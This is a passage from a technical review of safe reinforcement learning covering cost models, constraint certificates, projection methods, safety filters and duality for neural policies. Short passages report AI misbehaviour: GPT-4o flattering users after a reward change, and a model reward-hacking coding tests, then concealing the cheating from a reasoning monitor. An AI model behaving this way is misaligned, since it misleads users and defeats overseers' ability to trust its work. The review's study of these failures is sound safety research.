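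That would be a serious flaw, but the loss above doesn't have it. It includes a label term for both responses in every pair, so the labels grow in step with the comparisons, and the same example then gives a score of −0.45. More comparisons of this kind can't push a response labelled safe above zero either. At zero, the label term pulls the score down with a force of σ(0) = 0.5, and a comparison with a response whose score is negative pulls it up with less than that. (A neural network can't set each score independently, so it may still get individual responses wrong.)

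Their other objection, that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords, has better support. One of their prompts is about how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The cost model scored the response as unsafe, although it only explained that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model also gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

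Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. For the first two rows of the table, they trained the classifier on the training split of the Safe RLHF data, and the test used 1,000 labelled responses from the same dataset. For the last row, an expert checked responses that each model had classified as safe. The results in that row are pooled here across the outputs of two trained policies.

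| | Safe RLHF cost model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 422 of 466 | 22 of 466 |
| Harmful responses missed | 0 of 534 | 8 of 534 |
| "Safe" verdicts the expert confirmed | 303 of 324 (93.5%) | 1,556 of 1,684 (92.4%) |

The new classifier is far more accurate overall. The old model's accuracy in this test is only 58%, well below what Dai and colleagues measured. A different threshold or model version may explain part of the gap. But the old model's errors all make a policy overcautious, whereas the new classifier misses eight harmful responses, and an optimiser can exploit such misses.

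The paper's claim of roughly 92% alignment with human judgement comes from the last row, which gives the share of "safe" verdicts that the expert confirmed. This measure leaves out every response that the classifier flagged. The model that the classifier replaces scores slightly higher on it.

The classifier caught all 21 unsafe responses in a held-out test set. Of 1,000 responses from the policy trained against it, the classifier passed 898 as safe, and the expert judged 56 of those 898 harmful. The first test is tiny and the two tests use different prompts, but the second is much closer to measuring E_π[e], and its result is much worse.

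The classifier may still be the better training signal, because a cost model that flags nearly everything gives a policy little guidance. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, human evaluators judged 57% of responses safe after training with the original Safe RLHF method and 71% after training with the new classifier swapped in. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite: in their experiment, a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined model. The choice of training examples may matter as much as the choice between labels and comparisons.

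### What the certificate covers

The word "certifiable" refers to the other half of the method. Pandit and colleagues drop the moving multiplier and charge a fixed penalty λ whenever the average cost is over the limit:

maximise J(π) − λ max(0, Ĉ(π) − d)

According to the theorem, if rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximises this expression earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty above R_max, making its total negative, while a policy within the limit incurs no penalty and totals at least zero. This proof assumes that rewards are never negative, but the theorem's condition allows rewards as low as −R_max, and λ must then be at least 2R_max/ε.

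The certificate covers the classifier's average score, so the 56 harmful responses that the classifier passed don't violate it. It also applies only to an exact optimum, which proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm used in the experiments, isn't guaranteed to find for a neural network. The experiments set the penalty λ to 20 without reference to R_max, the bound on reward. The training settings clip scores at 50. If that is the bound, a penalty of 20 guarantees a violation of at most 2.5, which rules out nothing because the cost is a probability and can't exceed 1. When Pandit and colleagues raised λ to 30, all the responses they plotted fell in the region the classifier scores as safe, but many lost much of their helpfulness.

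A moderate penalty may still be enough, for a reason the theorem doesn't use. When strong duality holds, any fixed penalty above the optimal Lagrange multiplier makes the exact optimum satisfy the limit fully, but only for the modelled cost. For the hospital robot, any penalty above 1 would be enough.

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to including the missing term. It analyses best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the best combined score, and its bound accounts for errors in the reward and cost models. One term in the bound is the models' root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, multiplied by a factor that grows as the preferred policy concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely gives. For the cost model that was wrong 1% of the time, the error is 0.1 and the factor is about 5, so their product is about 0.5,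 which is the harm that the limit failed to catch.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Training the cost model until its error is small enough might solve the problem, and *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) works out how small. The paper studies learned rewards, but its reasoning also applies to learned costs, because an error of e in the cost is an error of λe in the combined reward r − λĉ. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that data leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is the shortfall in true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

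The paper proves that if the data give every situation and action a nonzero probability, a small enough average error ε makes the distribution safe. However, the guaranteed ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest case. If one kind of response has a probability of one in a million and the tolerable regret is 0.1, the formula requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The paper also proves that the formula is tight to within a factor of √2.

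The negative result assumes a fixed error bound ε for the reward model. If some bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data, the distribution is unsafe, because a reward model could overrate all of those responses and still meet this bound. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose harmful answers have a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data look like that, so errors on such answers barely affect the reward model's measured error. Collecting cat-emoji data would fix the problem for that style but not for others. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, no data distribution is safe, since at least one of the policies must have a share of ε or less. With an error bound of 1%, a hundred such styles are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

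Fluri and colleagues analyze the worst case. By their definition, a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would never produce that model. They expect deep learning to do better than that and call their results weak evidence about current methods.

Developers have seen trained models exploit flawed rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, attributes this behavior partly to a reward added to training that was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the account, the added reward weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users who tried it early had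 liked it.

A second case, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), involves something very like a learned cost. OpenAI was training a frontier model on programming tasks, with automated tests as the reward. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, or to raise an exception that skipped them. In a further experiment, the researchers had another language model read the first one's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. With enough training, the reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating but much of the cheating continued, so the measured cost fell much further than the true one.

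### Heavy tails

The usual defence against errors in a learned reward is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model is fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's effectiveness depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

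Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except that, with probability 1/t, it gives a response whose reward is above t. This raises its average reward by about 1 or more. If the reference policy gives such responses with probability 1/t², the divergence between the two policies is only about 0.006 at t = 1,000. It tends to zero as t grows, so the penalty disappears while the gain in reward remains. If the reference probability is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence stays close to 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and are no more useful than the reference policy. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, the optimal policy does become more useful as the penalty weakens.

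Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found results mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, though Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of usefulness. Bounding the reward also prevents this failure, but it doesn't help with the earlier example, in which no error was larger than 1 and the policy that did harm half the time had a divergence of only 1.6.

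When harm is heavy-tailed, a cost model trained on comparisons can rank runs correctly and still underestimate the worst ones. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that one failure often leads to more, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger a moment later. If three runs have true costs of 1, 2 and 100, the scores 1, 2 and 3 put them in the right order, but their average is 2 instead of about 34. With a limit of 10, a serious violation would be mistaken for compliance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the same way more than 99% of the time when two scores differ by 5, so their choices provide little information about whether the true difference is 5 or 98.

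Li, Ruan and Geng's remedy is a "dead zone". The loss pushes the score of an unsafe run above some positive number δ, rather than just above zero. They prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe run then has a higher score at each step of training than it would without the dead zone. This moves the scores in the right direction, but the theorem doesn't show that they reach the true costs, and someone still has to choose δ.

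### Margins and fresh labels

The equation for true cost also suggests a more general remedy. If E_π[e] is at most b, limiting the modelled cost to d − b keeps the true cost within d. FlexDOME's safety margin does this for estimation error. This is difficult to do for a cost model because b has to hold for a policy that doesn't exist yet, on responses nobody has labelled.

Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing the multiplier cautiously by resampling the calibration prompts many times, computing a multiplier for each sample, and using one from the upper end of the range. They offer this as a heuristic without a proof. It allows for an unlucky choice of prompts, but the same cost model scores every sample, so resampling doesn't correct for harmful responses that the model fails to detect.

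Experiments by Chittepu and colleagues show how hard it is to check such a method with a cost model like the one it uses. With best-of-N sampling, raising the penalty clearly reduced harm as scored by a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, but there was almost no change when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Chittepu and colleagues prefer the first result because GPT's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness largely move together, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is a fair objection to GPT as a judge, but the cost model that selected the responses and the one that graded them were trained on data labelled with the same 14 harm categories, so they may well miss the same harms.

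Collecting new labels as the policy changes addresses the problem more directly. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues generated responses with the current policy, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models. Li, Ruan and Geng keep updating the cost model while the policy trains. In the example with the 50-fold increase, labelling a hundred of the new policy's responses would reveal about fifty harmful ones that the cost model had scored as safe.

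Relabelling weakens the link to the convergence theorem, which assumes one fixed cost function. Each round is a new problem with a new cost, and by the end of the round the policy's responses have moved away from those that people labelled at the start. The labels also contain errors. The crowdworkers for Safe RLHF had passed a screening test with at least 90% accuracy, but they agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time.

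## What do proofs assume when they project a policy or an action back to safety?

Even with a correct cost function, an algorithm must handle policy updates or individual actions that would break the limit. Many algorithms use projection, which replaces a forbidden point with the nearest permitted one. If a dial may go no higher than 10, projection changes a setting of 12 to 10 and leaves a setting of 7 unchanged.

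Whether a computer can carry out this step exactly, as the proofs assume, depends on what the algorithm projects:

| What the algorithm projects | Permitted set | What the computation needs |
|---|---|---|
| The Lagrange multiplier | An interval from zero to a fixed maximum | A comparison with each end |
| The policy's parameters | A convex set chosen in advance, such as a ball | A formula for simple shapes, an optimisation for others |
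| The policy | Every policy whose expected cost is within the limit | The expected cost of policies that nobody has run |
| An action | Every action that keeps the system safe from its current state | A model of what each action leads to |

The proofs also tend to need a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in it, and projecting two points onto the set never moves them further apart. Both properties fail if the permitted region surrounds a forbidden disc. The disc's centre is equally far from every point on the edge, so it has no single nearest point. Two points close together on either side of the centre are projected to opposite sides of the disc, which moves them further apart.

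The multiplier's interval is convex. The set of policies within the limit is also convex when expressed as occupancy measures, but generally not when expressed as neural network weights, which the next two algorithms use.

### How CPO limits each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy met during training to respect the limit, not only the last one. The obstacle is that nobody knows a new policy's cost before running it. Their algorithm, CPO, estimates the cost from runs of the current policy πₖ. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more an action adds to the expected total cost than the current policy's average choice in the same state. Each update picks the policy π with the highest estimated reward, subject to

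C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The average is over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take in them. If the new policy visits different states, the estimate is wrong. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy within a small KL divergence δ of the current one, in a region called the trust region.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true cost satisfies

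C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The bound starts from the limit and not from the previous policy's cost, so overshoots don't add up from one update to the next.

For the hospital robot, suppose δ is 0.01 and an update raises the probability of the shortcut from 0.24 to 0.30. Then ε is 0.06, and the bound allows a cost of 3.76 against a limit of 3. The true cost is exactly 3, because the example has only one state and so the estimate is exact. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, costs are ten times as large, so the limit for the same behaviour becomes 30 and the bound becomes 114. This guarantees nothing, since even a robot that always takes the shortcut has a cost of 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, has the same weakness for discount factors near 1. It also notes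 that such bounds omit the error from estimating costs and advantages from sampled runs.

Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that never overshoots. It penalizes moving away from the current policy by adding enough to the estimated cost to cover the worst possible error. When γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that training would hardly progress, so CPO allows some overshoot in exchange for larger steps.

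The code departs further from the theorem, because the update above is too expensive to solve for a neural network. Let x be the change in the network's weights, g and b the gradients of the estimated reward and cost, and H the matrix that describes how the KL divergence curves around the current policy. The code solves

maximise gᵀx  subject to  (C(πₖ) − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The algorithm replaces the cost with a linear approximation and the trust region with a quadratic one. It approximates the products with H⁻¹ using the conjugate gradient method, then shrinks the step until sampled estimates of the cost and the divergence satisfy the original conditions. If the current policy is so far over the limit that the approximate problem has no solution, the algorithm takes a recovery step chosen only to lower cost.

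Achiam and colleagues recommend a further margin because of these approximations. They add to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. This is sensible engineering, but the bound doesn't determine how large the margin has to be.

### PCPO projects after the update

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, an algorithm that splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost limit. It then projects the resulting policy onto the set of policies whose estimated cost is within the limit.

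If the current policy is within the limit, PCPO's worst-case bound on cost is the same as CPO's. If the policy exceeds the limit by v, δ in the bound becomes δ + αv², where α is larger when the cost responds only weakly to changes in the weights. PCPO can therefore start from a policy that violates the constraint, but its guarantee weakens as the violation grows.

The code again replaces the cost with a linear approximation, so the projection has a simple formula. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real set of safe policies may not be convex, but argue that the approximation is accurate enough if steps are small. Their convergence analysis still assumes that the constraint set is closed and convex.

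Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that no theory bounds the difference between the original problem and the approximations in CPO and PCPO. Their alternative avoids convex approximations and carries out the projection with ordinary gradient steps. On a non-convex problem, though, gradient steps may stop somewhere other than the nearest safe policy. (Language-model training mostly uses proximal policy optimisation, which replaces the exact trust-region update with something cheaper still.)

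### What happens when the limit is curved

An example with two parameters shows the problem with a straight-line approximation. Suppose the cost is x² + y² and the limit is 1, so the safe set is a disc of radius 1. The policy is at (1, 0), on the edge of the disc, and the reward step takes it to (1.3, 0.5).

The exact projection onto the disc is about (0.93, 0.36), which has a cost of 1. But the algorithm projects onto a straight-line approximation of the limit, which at (1, 0) is x ≤ 1. The nearest point that satisfies it is (1, 0.5), which has a cost of 1.25, so the projected policy is still 25% over the limit. The safe set here is convex, so the violation comes entirely from the approximation.

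Small steps reduce the excess but don't remove it. Halving the reward step cuts it to a quarter of its size, or about 6%. The next update also starts from a fresh approximation at (1, 0.5), and if it takes no reward step, its projection reduces the excess from 0.25 to about 0.01. But how small the steps must be depends on the curvature, which nobody knows for a neural network.

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, put the curvature into the constraint. If g is a safety measure that must not exceed zero, their method, SCPO, requires

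g(θ) + ∇g(θ)ᵀx + (ℓ/2) ‖x‖² ≤ 0

where θ is the current weights, x the change in them and ℓ an upper bound on the curvature. If ℓ is large enough, every x that satisfies this is safe. In the disc example, the true curvature is 2 and the formula reproduces the disc exactly.

SCPO works without the gradient ∇g, which is usually unavailable, by recording recent changes to the weights and the safety measurements that followed. It considers only combinations of those changes and adds an allowance for curvature. The resulting problem is convex, and its size depends on the number of recorded changes, not the number of weights. If the first policy is safe and ℓ is a valid bound, then every later policy is also safe, by induction. A designer can get a safe first policy by taking a certified backup controller and adding a neural network that initially outputs zero.

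But ℓ is an estimate, based on the slopes seen so far. In the disc example, an ℓ of half the true value gives a result 9% over the limit. SCPO guards against this by measuring the safety of each projected policy and trying again with a larger ℓ if the policy fails. In practice, safety therefore depends on the measurement, which covers a finite set of scenarios. In one experiment, a network's output had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4 over a whole interval, but the algorithm checked only 64 points. The other experiment was also small. Its controller moved a point mass along a line, and it remained stable while learning from a deliberately harmful expert.

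SCPO also measures each update before projecting it, when the policy may still be unsafe. The measurements therefore have to come from a simulator, or the system will try out policies the method is supposed to reject.

### Correcting actions instead of policies

CPO and PCPO limit expected cost, which is the weakest of the four promises. A safety filter is meant to provide the strongest, that no step is ever unsafe. It checks each action just before the system carries it out and replaces it if necessary.

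The filter must check that the robot can still stop after an action, because an action that does no immediate harm can leave it moving too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose the hospital robot is 2 metres from a bed and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. For the next second, its policy may choose any acceleration up to 1 m/s². If it chooses 1 m/s², the robot will end that second half a metre from the bed, moving at 2 m/s and needing 2 metres to stop. The largest acceleration that still leaves room to stop is about 0.30 m/s², so the filter replaces 1 with 0.30.

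That calculation depends on a model of the brakes. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it will hit the bed at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the filter computed the projection exactly.

The states from which the robot can always avoid a collision form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how a program can compute this set for a finite model by working backwards. The program starts with a list of unsafe states and adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move to a listed state. It repeats this until the list stops growing, and the states left off the list form the set. A shield then blocks any action that could lead to a listed state, either by offering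 the agent only safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice.

Treating the environment as an opponent may leave no safe action if sensors can fail or other vehicles can behave wildly. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the most cautious behaviour afterwards would keep the chance of an accident within the next h steps at or below a threshold. The threshold applies to each step separately, so the total risk can exceed it. If a risky action has a 10% chance of causing an accident and the threshold is 10%, the shield permits it four times in a row, for a total risk of about 34%.

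Shields can handle models with billions of states, according to the overview, but real applications may need far more. Continuous systems are harder. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that the standard exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated car has more than 40 observation dimensions, so they train neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy.

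Projection is undefined when no safe action exists, for instance because someone has pushed the robot. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to balance staying close to the proposed action against reducing the predicted harm. When every action is harmful, the filter tends towards the least harmful one. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, it achieved a 99.95% safety rate in a walking task and kept 97% of the reward earned without it. Under a strong push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person it was protecting. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect filter would give the best safe policy, but state that this is not a guarantee for the learned filter they deploy.

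### Can safety and performance be separated?

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not impair learning, though engineers often assume it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. Any algorithm that trains behind such a filter stays safe throughout training. If the algorithm converges on ordinary problems, it also converges on the filtered one, and the best policy it can learn, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

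Treating the filter as part of the environment leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The filter lets every safe action through, so the best safe policy is still available. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can gain by choosing unsafe actions.

Safety can still reduce performance under what Oh and colleagues call "complete separation", because the comparison is with the best policy that never fails, not with the best policy overall. If the shortcut through the ward carries any risk of collision, however small, a perfect filter blocks it and the hospital robot always takes the corridor.

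The theorem also assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the world is stationary. With this approach, most of the difficulty of safe reinforcement learning lies in building the filter. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on two driving tasks. One used a learned estimate of which states are safe, and reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, to check that the car could still come to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task, and its policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. These results are good evidence that a filter can work when the simulation is accurate, but weaker evidence for the claim about optimality, because a filter with an imperfect fallback policy may block some safe actions.

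### When different actions have the same effect

A second difficulty is that a theorem about the best policy doesn't show that a learning algorithm will find it. In the braking example, the filter turns accelerations of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 into 0.30, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. If the best acceleration is 0.1, changing the policy's proposal from 1 to 0.7 doesn't improve the reward, so the algorithm has no slope to follow there.

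Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a projection. A developer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns its effects from experience, or as the last layer of the policy, so the algorithm differentiates through it. They prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. For a class of algorithms with random policies, the individual updates are also identical.

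For deterministic policies, treating the projection as part of the environment differs from treating it as part of the policy. When it is part of the environment, a perfect estimate of each action's value would be flat in the direction of the projection, but errors in a real estimate can leave a slope that helps learning. When it is part of the policy, the projection's derivative in that direction is exactly zero, regardless of how accurate the value estimate is.

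The experiments fit this analysis. Markgraf and colleagues trained deterministic policies on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With the projection inside the policy, several runs failed to converge, and results were clearly worse than with the projection outside it on every task except the pendulum. Penalising the distance between the proposed and corrected actions mostly solved the problem. With the better of two such penalties, projecting inside the policy matched or beat projecting outside it on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

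Aliasing doesn't reduce safety, because the projection still corrects every action of a badly trained policy. The penalties do change the objective, however, and they slightly reduced the performance of random policies on the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region.

Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the set of safe actions is convex, so that each unsafe action has only one nearest safe action. They call this assumption mild because designers usually build a convex set inside the true safe set anyway. But when a robot is heading straight for a pillar, swerving left and swerving right are both safe while the average of the two is not, so a convex set of safe actions must exclude one of them. A filter that uses such a set is no longer perfect in the sense of Oh and colleagues, and may block the best safe policy.

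### What is a safe action for a language model?

For a language model, an action may be a piece of text or a call to a tool, such as one that sends emails or orders medicine. If a program can check a rule, the system can enforce it exactly. For example, to ban a list of words, the system can set the probability of any token that would complete a banned word to zero and rescale the rest. This is an exact projection because the result is the closest distribution to the original, in KL divergence, that never produces a banned token. It takes almost no computation.

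This approach also suits tool calls. Suppose a hospital assistant may order no more than 4 grams of paracetamol per patient per day. A program can add up each patient's orders for the day and block any order that would exceed the limit. It has to keep the running total as part of the state, because a limit on each order alone would allow ten orders of 4 grams.

Projecting to the nearest permitted action is a poor way to correct a drug order. An order for 6 grams might be a slip for 0.6, and the nearest permitted dose would still be almost seven times the intended dose. Rejecting the order and asking again is safer. For text, there is no obvious distance to minimise, which is one reason systems tend to refuse instead of giving the most similar harmless answer.

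The program also enforces only the rule as written. Four grams may be dangerous for a patient with liver disease, but the program can account for that only if the diagnosis is in the records it reads. The overview of shields makes the same point about robots. A shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an object correctly.

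Rules about consequences are harder to enforce than rules about which tools an agent can call. A filter can block every call to a "delete file" tool, but an agent that can also run code might delete the file with a script. No program can determine what every possible script will do. Restricting the script's permissions is more reliable, because the operating system then checks each operation as it happens.

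There is no exact check for a rule such as "do not give advice that could hurt this person". A developer can block whatever a trained classifier flags, but such a filter misses the same kinds of harm as a learned cost model.

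## Does the proof still hold when the policy is a large neural network?

Language models and the controllers of most robots that learn are neural networks, but the convergence theorem of Ding and colleagues covers a policy stored as a table, with one adjustable number for each state-action pair. Neither the reward nor the safe set is convex in the policy's parameters, so a gradient method could get stuck at a poor policy. Ding and colleagues get around this by using a convexity that appears only when the policy is described in another way, and a neural network has only part of that convexity.

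### Hidden convexity

Suppose that on each trip the hospital robot enters the crowded ward with probability p and otherwise takes the corridor. Once inside the ward, it hurries with probability q. The reward is 0 for taking the corridor, 1 for hurrying through the ward, and −1 for walking through the ward at a normal pace, which takes longer than the corridor. Only hurrying endangers patients, so it has a cost of 1. The expected cost per trip is pq, and the limit is 0.2.

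A robot has zero cost if it always enters and never hurries (p = 1, q = 0), or if it never enters but would always hurry if it did (p = 0, q = 1). Averaging the probabilities of these two policies gives p = q = 0.5, which has a cost of 0.25 and exceeds the limit, so the set of safe policies isn't convex.

We can also describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which here is the share of trips through the corridor, through the ward at walking pace, and through the ward in a hurry. The two policies have shares of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has zero cost and belongs to the policy that enters the ward on half its trips and never hurries. (We recover a policy from its occupancy measure by dividing how often the robot takes each action in a state by how often it is in that state.) Reward and cost are linear in these shares, and the possible occupancy measures form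 a convex polytope, so the problem is a linear program. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) call this hidden convexity in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

Strong duality follows from it, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove for bounded rewards. Let v(d) be the most reward that any policy can earn within a limit of d. Take the best policies for two different limits and average their occupancy measures. The result belongs to a single policy, which earns the average of the two rewards and costs at most the average of the two limits. That makes v a concave function, and a concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. Slater's condition ensures that the line isn't vertical. If its slope is λ*, every policy π satisfies

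J(π) ≤ v(C(π)) ≤ v(d) + λ* (C(π) − d)

Moving the last term to the left shows that, with the multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above v(d), the best safe reward. The duality gap is the difference between the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ* and v(d), so it is zero. For the robot with two decisions, v(d) = d and λ* = 1.

This argument requires a single known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a probability is known only to within a range and the policy is evaluated on the worst case in that range. The worst case for reward can then differ from the worst case for cost, so no single occupancy measure describes the policy and the duality gap is positive, though the gap falls to zero if the probability is known exactly.

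Strong duality guarantees that an optimal Lagrange multiplier exists, but not that training will find it or the corresponding policy. For that, Ding and colleagues rely on the policy being a table. Their algorithm follows the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. With a tabular policy, one step multiplies each action's probability by exp(η A(s, a)/(1 − γ)), where A is the action's advantage at the current multiplier, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Each state has its own parameters, so improving the policy in one state doesn't change it in the others. With ordinary gradients, Ding and colleagues prove only a convergence rate of 1/T^(1/4). That bound grows with the number of states and actions, and it requires a starting policy that already gets at least as much reward as the best safe one.

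### When a network can't tell two decisions apart

A network uses the same weights in many states. As an extreme case, suppose the robot's network picks the bolder option with the same probability x in both of its decisions. Its expected reward is then 2x² − x and its expected cost is x². The limit allows any x up to about 0.45, but the reward is negative for every x between 0 and 0.5, so the best safe choice is x = 0, with a reward of 0. With a table, the robot could earn 0.2 by entering on a fifth of trips and always hurrying.

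No value of λ leads this network to a good safe policy. If λ is below 1, the best x is 1, where the cost is five times the limit. If λ is above 1, the best x is 0. At λ = 1 the two tie, and the Lagrangian is 0.2. The highest reward the network can earn safely is 0, so the duality gap is 0.2. Slater's condition holds because x = 0 is strictly within the limit, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee strong duality for a network.

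A mixture that chooses x = 1 on a fifth of trips and x = 0 on the rest would still work, giving a reward of 0.2 at exactly the permitted cost. If the policy were stored as a table, a single policy would have the same occupancy measure as the mixture. Here no value of x produces that occupancy measure, so a developer who deploys one network can't reproduce it.

Large networks are much more flexible, and Paternain and colleagues prove a bound for that case. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the weights comes within ν of it in every state, where ν is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If rewards and costs are at most 1 in size, the value of the network's priced problem then falls short of the best safe reward by at most

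(1 + λ) ν / (1 − γ)

For the original robot, with one decision per trip, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the maximum loss in reward is 20ν. An error of ν = 0.01 therefore takes at most 0.2 from a best reward of 3. Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network.

The bound is weaker when the limit on harm is low, so a lower limit requires a more accurate network. The multiplier λ in the bound is the one for a limit lowered by ν/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 in this example. If the hospital's limit is 0.03, the lowered limit is −0.07, which no policy can meet. The multiplier is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

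The condition on ν also applies to every state, which for a language model means every possible prompt. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in the literature don't satisfy such a condition, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot facing a pillar might do best to swerve left half the time and right half the time, but a bell curve with that mean is most likely to send it straight ahead. (A language model outputs a separate probability for each token, so it avoids this particular problem.)

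Their convergence result also assumes that, for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, a separate reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy within a fixed distance δ of the best one the network can represent. This is the hardest part of training, and Ding and colleagues object that it isn't clear how to do it, because the problem is not convex in the network's weights.

Paternain and colleagues tested both parts of their theory on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they used a shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best policy for each weight on the safety constraint. It shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. The gap grew when they merged neighbouring cells so that the policy had to treat them alike, and with the coarsest merging the agent couldn't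 learn a successful policy.

Ying and colleagues do not assume a perfect optimiser, but one step of their proof can fail for a neural network. For each update, that step takes a point a short way along the straight line from the current occupancy measure to the best one, and requires that nearby parameters produce it. To guarantee such parameters, Ying and colleagues assume that the policy class can represent every policy, and that parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one within a small neighbourhood. Their guarantee covers the average of the training policies, and its error bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of updates.

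The paper suggests that a deep network can satisfy the assumption because it usually has more weights than it needs. But extra weights prevent a one-to-one correspondence between weights and policies. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. That number can be as close to 1 as we like, so even a very small neighbourhood contains different weights that give the same policy. The network in the paper's experiment has ReLU units, and its roughly 5,000 weights are too few to represent every policy on a grid of 40,000 states with five actions each. It learned the task anyway, which suggests that the assumption is stronger than training requires.

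### Approximation bias

Other theorems include a term for the error that arises because the network can't represent every policy. A natural gradient step is meant to raise or lower the probability of each action in line with its advantage. It can do this exactly when the policy is a table, but with a network it can only make the change in weights that comes closest. The remaining error is the approximation bias.

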